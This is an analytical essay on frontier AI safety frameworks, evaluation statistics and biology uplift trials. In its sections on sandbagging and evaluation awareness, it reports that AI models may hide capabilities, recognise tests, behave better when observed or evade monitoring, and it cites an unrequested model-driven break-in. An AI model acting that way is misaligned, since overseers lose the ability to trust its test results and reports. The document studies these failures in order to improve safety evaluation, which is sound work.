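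### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI decides which risks get this treatment by five criteria, and a risk has to meet all of them to become a Tracked Category:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the level at which OpenAI calls a harm severe.
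- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly stop it once it had begun.

To meet the second criterion, a test has to give consistent results when repeated, and its score has to rise and fall with the danger. OpenAI therefore has to believe each step of the reasoning that connects the harm to the test.

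Risks that don't meet every criterion can become Research Categories, for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements and to share summaries where feasible. OpenAI puts a capability there either because researchers can't yet measure it rigorously, or because it causes no severe harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction, is there for the first reason, as OpenAI wrote that the threat models were not mature enough. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards fit the second reason better, although both are also hard to measure. All three still affect what OpenAI plans to do. If a model reaches High in any tracked area, OpenAI plans to respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.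 If a model sandbags, OpenAI would find a way to overcome the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI had other reasons for moving nuclear weapons and persuasion. It made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category because much of the knowledge needed is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The last reason also concerns measurement, but the obstacle is legal rather than scientific. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, since the framework covers only severe harms as OpenAI defines them, and that many of the problems persuasion raises need societal solutions. OpenAI addresses persuasion through usage policies and investigations of misuse.

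One objection to the measurability criterion is that it favors risks that are easy to test, when how hard a risk is to measure has nothing to do with how bad it would be. Biology has plenty of exam questions because universities teach it, but universities don't test students on deceiving their supervisors. The break-in at Hugging Face is a practical example of the problem. OpenAI was tracking hacking ability, but a model that carries out an attack nobody asked for is largely a case of long-range autonomy.

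A threshold that nobody can test can't guide decisions. OpenAI's 2023 "country-wide change agent" threshold is an example. Staff could not have known when a model had reached it, and executives could always have said that it hadn't. Such a threshold may be worse than none, because outsiders will think a limit exists.

The reply is correct about thresholds, but it doesn't justify waiting for a test before taking precautions. OpenAI, for example, has no nuclear capability threshold, but it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building nuclear weapons and checks that they do. A developer can likewise restrict and monitor what a model does inside the company without first measuring how likely the model is to misbehave.

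### Two definitions of automated AI research

OpenAI does track the risk that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up until people can't keep control, even though this risk is very hard to measure. OpenAI itself calls it a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration".

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is that the model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and that this pace lasts for several months.

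Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold at a doubled rate of progress, at which a year's worth of ordinary progress would take six months. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold rate, at which the same progress would take about ten weeks. Because gains multiply, doubling the rate turns a 9-fold gain over a given period into an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which is the example Anthropic gives. A fivefold rate would turn it into a gain of about 59,000-fold (9⁵).

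Both companies define the danger by its effect on the pace of research. If they can observe research speeding up, they don't have to guess whether a coding test predicts useful research. But to observe this, they need a unit of progress, a baseline and a way to identify what caused the speedup.

A "generation" is a poor unit, because the company decides when to give a model a new name. The baseline also depends on which dates are used. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in early December 2024 and o3 in mid-April 2025, about nineteen weeks apart, and a fifth of that is close to the four weeks in its example. Counting from the first preview of o1 in September 2024 to the announcement of o3 that December gives fourteen weeks, and a fifth of that is less than three.

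A score might be a better unit. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites a gain of about 16.6 points a year for the best models on this index. If that rate doubled, they would gain about eight points in a quarter instead of four. One unusually good release could produce the difference, so an observer would need several quarters to be reasonably sure that the rate had doubled.

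The cause of faster progress is even harder to identify. A company's progress might double because it bought twice as many chips. Attributing the gain to AI requires an estimate of how fast the company would have moved without it. The company could take AI tools away from some teams for a month and compare them with the rest, but teams share computing power and ideas, so the comparison would not measure the effect on the whole company. Engineers who write code twice as fast may also spend the time they save waiting for experiments to finish.

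The lagging indicator would also come late. If "several months" means three, at four weeks per generation about three generations of models would arrive before OpenAI could confirm that the pace had lasted. OpenAI would have to rely on the leading indicator to act in time, but it has not specified what test would show that a research agent is superhuman. It would help if both companies regularly published their estimates of the speedup, with the method and range of error, well before either threshold was close.

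### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for using perplexity as a measure of progress that several companies could share, to compare developers and inform common safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then its loss, or log-perplexity, is

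L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By the formula, these correspond to giving the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

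Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them today. The usual tests, such as OpenAI's for biology, start from a particular harm, so they can't detect a danger nobody has thought of. The proposed perplexity limit needs no threat model. It rests on the idea that surprising abilities mostly come from better prediction, and Pachocki adds that the measure works however much of the research is automated.

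Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman repeated the case for shared limits eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismissed the post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since Pachocki did name a range of scores to worry about. But as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, OpenAI has specified neither the first limit nor the evidence a developer would need to cross it.

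Perplexity is a useful measurement because it needs no human graders, and nobody has to find the right prompt to bring out the model's ability. But companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models' losses per token can't be compared directly. If two models each have a total loss of 8 on the same sentence, and one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the problem.

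Perplexity is much more weakly linked to what a finished model can do. It reflects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, almost entirely through training done after pretraining.

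Anthropic's chief science officer raised the same objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them. First, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, developers could make their loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions.

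Ivanov estimated how much the first drawback matters, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained base model, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading closed models, but if it holds for them, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be even smaller, because developers under a cap would put more effort into training after pretraining than the developers of these models did.

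Ivanov's footnote describes a way to game perplexity. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability, but it can still be arbitrarily capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, which may well be true if outsiders choose the text and keep it secret.

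Perplexity therefore seems better suited to deciding when a model needs closer examination than to deciding whether it is safe. Alongside it, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies already collect scores for overall capability. The ability to evade monitoring is close to one that OpenAI made a Research Category in 2025 because it could weaken other safeguards. Measuring the speedup in AI research requires the same baseline and proof of cause as the thresholds for automated research.

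## What a model's test results can and cannot show

After testing a model, a developer has to work out how much the score should change its estimate of the danger. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance its new model is above a capability threshold. It runs a fairly easy test that 95% of models above the threshold and 60% of models below it would pass. A pass is the bad result, because it means the model reached the indicative threshold.

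Among a thousand models in this position, 200 would be above the threshold, of which 190 would pass and 10 would fail. Of the 800 below it, 480 would pass and 320 would fail. In total, 670 models would pass, and 190 of those would be above the threshold, so a pass should raise the developer's estimate from 20% to about 28%. Of the 330 that would fail, only 10 would be above the threshold, so a failure should lower the estimate to about 3%.

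The likelihood ratio measures how strong a result is as evidence. It is the probability of getting that result from a model above the threshold, divided by the probability of getting it from a model below:

LR = P(result | above) / P(result | below)

Multiplying the current odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A pass has a ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the odds to about 0.40. A failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, which lowers them to about 0.03. A result with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

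A low score on an easy test can help rule out danger, but a high score is only weak evidence of it. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google takes a low score on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry as an indirect sign that a model is less likely to help someone cause harm. It gives a high score less weight, because an attacker would need much more than the kind of knowledge the questions test.

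A pass on a hard test is more informative than a fail. The figures below are invented and all start from a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold.

| Test | Models above that pass | Models below that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Hard | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |
| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |

A test is saturated when nearly every new model passes it. Failing the test would still be evidence of safety, but with these figures only about 4% of models fail, and the developer learns almost nothing from the 96% that pass. The developer then needs a harder test, but failing a harder test is weaker evidence of safety.

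Nobody knows the pass rates, for the same reason that nobody can calculate the precision and recall of OpenAI's tests. In the easy example, recall is 95% but precision is only 28%. Precision also depends on the starting estimate of how many models are above the threshold. If half were, the same test would have a precision of 61%. A developer therefore can't promise high precision for a test without saying how common dangerous models are.

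More tests help only if they can go wrong for different reasons. Two independent failures on the easy test would lower the estimate from 20% to about 0.4%. But if the same team tested the model twice with the same inadequate tools, the second failure would barely lower the estimate further. Google retired several of its older cybersecurity tests because they added little to what it learned from its main one.

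Even rough pass rates are worth publishing because they let readers see where they disagree. Developers often state their conclusions in words instead. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made the company less certain. An outsider can't tell from those words whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold.

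### A score is a lower bound

The 95% figure in the example depends on testers bringing out most of what a dangerous model can do, but sometimes they bring out only a small part of it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which models had to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

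The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a test result. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. That is about 18% for ten attempts and 98% for two hundred. Google allowed Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. This scoring is reasonable for hacking because, unlike in the invented biology quiz, an attacker can usually tell which attempt worked.

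Passing a test shows that a model can do at least what the test required. When a model fails, testers can't be sure whether it lacked the ability or they failed to bring it out. The 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* therefore recommended testing models with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and leaving a safety buffer for enhancements not yet invented. OpenAI has adopted much the same view, and it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations when necessary. It also says testers should try fine-tuning any model whose weights it plans to release, because anyone with the weights could do the same.

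Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on ability, since testers have no principled way to know whether they have found the best method. They are right that no test can prove a limit, but a developer can still learn a good deal from a failure. If skilled testers with good tools would get 95% of dangerous models to pass, a failure divides the odds of danger by eight. If their tools are so poor that only 60% of dangerous models and 20% of the others would pass, a failure only halves the odds and leaves an 11% chance of danger. The debate should be about which of these cases describes the testing, and readers cannot judge that if a developer reports a failure without describing its elicitation.

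Barnett and Thiergart say that, to assess misuse, testers have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think this is possible in principle against amateurs, especially if the testers can use a version of the model without safety training. It is much harder against a government with expert staff, and testers lose most of their advantage if someone steals the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, considers a rule that testers should put more effort into elicitation than an attacker probably would, after adjusting for the quality of the effort. It calls this rule likely too conservative and does not settle how much effort is enough. The rule seems less excessive for a model that will be on sale for a year, because a test team has a few weeks, while attackers can learn from one another for as long as the model is available.

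Testing for automated AI research is a partial exception. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) points out that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. If Google's own staff can't get a model to speed up their work, that is fairly good evidence that others can't either. This argument doesn't cover a model that hides its ability or acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart warn that such a model might use abilities no tester had found.

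### Safety margins and alert thresholds

A developer can allow for missed ability by acting before a score reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a score of 80 on a hacking test would mean real danger, and the developer expects better scaffolds to add 10 points before the next round of testing and further training to add 5. It should then act when a model scores 65. The 10 and the 5 are forecasts, and Anthropic had problems with forecasts of this kind when it used a sixfold margin in 2023.

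Google calls the lower level an alert threshold. Under version 3.1 of its framework, a model that reaches this threshold may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. Google then assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually with added protections. It may test more often or change the threshold if progress is so fast that the buffer is no longer adequate. If it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

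In November 2025, for example, Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The main hacking test had 12 hard challenges, each covering a single difficult step such as writing an attack for a known vulnerability. Google's Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It used an unintended shortcut in two of these, but Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both challenges without the shortcuts, and counted them.

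A test on which a model gets 11 out of 12 is close to saturated. Google had expected this and worked with an outside firm on 13 harder challenges, each a full attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model was above the alert threshold and below the critical level, and kept its protections in place. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records the same finding for the next version.

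Having the harder test ready was good practice. But the critical level concerns how much a model helps attackers, and an attacker with some skill could take over where the model gets stuck. A model could therefore fail all 13 attacks and still be a great help with them. This makes zero out of 13, the failure in the "hard" row of the table, weaker evidence than it looks.

Changing a threshold can make it hard to compare one model's test results with another's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after more analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, but Google had updated its framework in the meantime and describes the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm. The new threshold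 may well be better, but without a result for Gemini 3 Pro under the old one, readers can't tell whether the model poses less risk or the threshold is just higher.

In a 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outside reviewers gave Google 25% for explaining how it accounts for later enhancements. They asked which enhancements Google had used and what forecasts showed that the buffer was wide enough.

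A margin also depends on the warning signs appearing before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could fail. The time between the warning sign and the dangerous ability could be shorter than the time between tests, or a single advance could produce both at once. More frequent testing would help only with the first problem.

### Models that hold back

The discussion so far has assumed that the model is trying its best. Sandbagging, when a model hides what it can do, breaks that assumption, and it can happen without the model scheming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 study, lists several causes of sandbagging, two of them accidental. A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppress it, so that the model fails the test but keeps the ability. Or the developer may train a model to stop openly refusing test questions,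 and the model may learn to answer them badly instead. Someone could also deliberately train a model to fail.

If sandbagging on the easy test lowers the pass rate among dangerous models from 95% to 70%, 60 of the 200 models above the threshold now fail, along with the same 320 from below it. So 60 of the 380 failures are dangerous, and a model that fails has a 16% chance of being dangerous instead of 3%. The likelihood ratio rises from one eighth to three quarters, which makes a failure much weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold, even though only about one in four of the dangerous models that would have passed are sandbagging.

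If sandbagging cut the pass rate among dangerous models to 50%, below the rate for safe ones, a failure would raise the estimate to 24%. Because the developer would see the same score in every case, it needs separate evidence about whether the model was sandbagging.

In the study on auditing games, one team prepared models that might underperform on evaluations, and a second team tried to catch the ones that did. The number that the second team misses gives at least a rough idea of how far to trust its methods, although the study had only five models and a real sandbagger might not resemble any of them. Evaluators can also train a model directly on the task to reveal what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart note that this training works only where people can supply examples of success, which rules out abilities that no human has.

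It is much less clear how often models sandbag in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment. Those situations were artificial, and the 70% above is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. The illustration does show that a fairly modest amount of sandbagging removes most of the reassurance from a failed test.

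### Whether models can tell that it is a test

A model that underperforms strategically has to recognize when it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and they have measured it by asking models, reading what they write, and looking at their internal activity.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurement of the first kind in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to sort them. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to come from a genuine need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

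The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Each company's newest model scored highest in its family, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. In a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 transcripts and nine models, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents. The two studies used different transcripts, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 does not measure a year's progress.

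These numbers are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts came from which model had written them, though this should not affect the score. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use. A set of questions that worked well for one model could also lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Measuring evaluation awareness therefore also depends on good elicitation, and a model that sandbags could hide this ability like any other. Li and colleagues took their real conversations from public collections, which may not match what any company's users send.

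Their study also measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, which is different from whether they think about it unprompted. The evidence for unprompted recognition comes from models' own words. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, mostly in unusual scenarios, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic said this did not undermine its view that the model was safe, but called it an "urgent sign" that its scenarios should be more realistic.

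A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so the 13% is another lower bound. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also examined that model's internal activity and found signs that it was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. The two figures come from different methods and different models, and neither measures how often the model was right.

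A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for safety if it changes the model's behavior, and there is some evidence that it does. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment on a successor to Claude Opus 4.5. When researchers suppressed one internal signal connected with being tested, the model misbehaved moderately more often. Suppressing other signals, including random ones for comparison, had much smaller effects. So the ordinary tests had probably made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did not believe it could learn much about that model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which means it expected the likelihood ratio described above to be close to 1.

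Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer than it is, because capability tests may understate what the model can do and tests of good behavior may overstate how well it will act. Because of the second error, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls benchmark scores for safety "optimistic upper bounds".

### How many questions, and how many failures

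Even with a fully cooperative model, a score has sampling error, because a different set of questions would have given a different score. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the invented 200-question quiz with a score of 56%, this gives the seven-point margin mentioned earlier. Four times as many questions would halve it.

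Tests of dangerous capability are often far smaller. If Google's 12 hard hacking challenges were a random sample of similar ones, a score of 11 out of 12 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 62% to nearly 100%. For the earlier models' score of 6 out of 12, the range is 21% to 79%. These ranges come from an exact calculation because the simple formula is unreliable with so few challenges. Assuming a random sample is generous, because people chose the challenges.

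Google publishes error bars for some tests. On a test of AI research skills, it ran Gemini 3 Pro 24 times on each of five tasks. It then repeatedly drew 16 runs at random, usually kept the best score from each draw, and reported the range in which 95% of the results fell. This range shows how much luck affected the score on those tasks, but not how much the score might have changed with five different tasks.

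Some results have no successes at all, such as the 0 out of 13 on the harder hacking test, and the formula above would then give a margin of zero. The rule of three handles this case. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

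Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 13 trials, the rule gives 23%, and the exact answer is 21%. A model that could complete one in five such attacks would still fail all 13 about one time in eighteen, so 13 failures alone can't rule out a model that succeeds quite often.

The rule matters even more for safeguards, where an acceptable failure rate may be tiny. To show with 95% confidence that a filter fails on fewer than one dangerous request in a million, a developer needs about three million independent trials without a single failure. If one request gets through, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials. Three million automated trials take 35 days at one a second, which is feasible. If a person had to spend a minute checking each answer, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Outside testers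 sent Gemini 3 Pro around 75,000 prompts about topics such as extremism. Even if no answer had been harmful, that many trials would support a limit of only one in 25,000, and the testers did report some harmful answers, though at a low rate.

Making the prompts independent is harder than producing enough of them. A developer could easily produce three million prompts by rewording 3,000 requests a thousand times each. But if the filter's success depends mostly on the underlying request, the developer has closer to 3,000 independent trials, and the limit is one in a thousand.

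Attackers don't send random requests. Even if each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting past the filter, someone who automated a million attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would do better by learning from each failure, and could then reuse a successful method. No number of random trials can bound the success rate of someone who is searching for a weak spot, so a developer needs skilled people to attack the filter and has to judge the result by how hard they tried.

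### Testing under the conditions of use

The margins of error in the last few paragraphs apply only to cases like the ones tested. If real use differs, the error can be larger, and adding questions won't reduce it. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study from March 2026, found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. It warns against using multiple-choice questions alone, or testing the bare model when customers will run it as an agent with tools. The size of the gap couldn't be predicted from results in one format, so developers can't apply a standard correction. A 20-point difference is nearly three times the sampling error of a 200-question quiz.

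Changes made after testing can also invalidate a result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when the conditions of use change so much that the old report no longer reasonably applies, for instance when the company lets customers fine-tune a model.

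The realism of a test also matters when the results are bad. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic wrote that a worrying transcript should change people's view of the risk only to the extent that a similar situation could arise in real use and the model would behave the same way there. This standard is fair if Anthropic also applies it to reassuring transcripts.

One way to make tests more realistic is to start with a real conversation, remove the last answer and have the new model write another. OpenAI researchers proposed this in 2025, partly to get around evaluation awareness. But Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes among its research priorities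 evaluations that still work when a model can recognize a test, which implies that developers do not yet have them.

A developer can test how well a model writes software under nearly real conditions by giving it real software to write. The developer can't test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack in the same way. The nearest safe substitute is a trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a chatbot's help.

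## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

An uplift trial is the closest thing this field has to a clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt the same task either with a chatbot and the internet or with the internet alone. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing who had the chatbot. The uplift is how much better the chatbot group does. Random assignment should make the groups similar, so a large gap in scores probably comes from the chatbot.

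If 10% of the internet group and 15% of the chatbot group succeed, the uplift is five percentage points, or a 1.5-fold increase. To interpret either figure, a reader needs to know who took part and what they tried to do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word does not specify the study design, the quantity estimated or even the direction of the effect.

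A trial, unlike a quiz, can show whether a beginner asks the wrong question, believes a wrong answer, or gets a right answer and then spills the sample. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) sets two requirements that a quiz cannot meet. The test should involve real people in something close to the feared situation, and it should compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet. Most public biology quizzes are also now saturated, as Epoch AI has documented.

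Even a trial done entirely on computers showed a difference between a model's knowledge and its usefulness to people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little biology background answered questions and did programming tasks. Those with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat trained experts on several benchmarks. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. The study was small, with 10 people on the written tasks and 47 on the programming ones.

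### From written plans to laboratory work

OpenAI published one of the first such trials in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone could fairly easily have produced gaps that large.

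Few developers followed with trials of their own. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

For that trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% ± 13% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error, but the Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stronger safeguards.

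Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5-fold or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8-fold, but Anthropic still declined to treat the model as safe because the result was so close to that threshold. It was right to be cautious. If ±13 is a 95% margin of error, the true ratio could be from about 1.4 to 4.4. If ±13 is the spread among about nine participants, the range is narrower but still includes 2.8.

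No model could have reached the upper line of 5-fold uplift, because the internet group scored 25% and even a perfect score in the other group would have been only a 4-fold uplift. A ratio depends heavily on how well the comparison group happens to do.

The same problem affected a harder trial in November 2025, in which Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the average of the internet group they were compared with. Anthropic had registered beforehand that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign. The ratio was 1.82 in the earlier trial of Opus 4 on this task, but the Opus 4.5 groups had four days instead of two, and the extra time raised the internet group's score as well. Calculated from the published ratios, the gap between the groups grew by half, from about 0.22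 for Opus 4 to 0.33 for Opus 4.5, while the ratio rose by only 8%.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included two more trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, people in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with the new model, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. If the grading still counted up to 18 such errors, 4.3 is just below the 4.5 that Anthropic had registered as a warning sign for Opus 4.5.

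In all of these trials, participants produced a document. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the laboratory work itself. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

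That outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The model group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without models, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

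### When "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

This trial's interval ranges from the model cutting people's chances of success by three quarters to more than doubling them, so the trial doesn't show that AI is no help to novices in the laboratory. The model might have raised their chances by as much as six or seven percentage points, and even two could matter if enough people try.

The trial was too small for its main question because hardly anyone succeeded. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To have 90% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, each group needs roughly

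n = 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula then gives about 72 people per group, and they aimed for 75. But suppose the rates are really 6% and 12%, which is still a doubling:

n = 8.56 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036 ≈ 385

The trial would have needed about 770 people, five times as many as it had.

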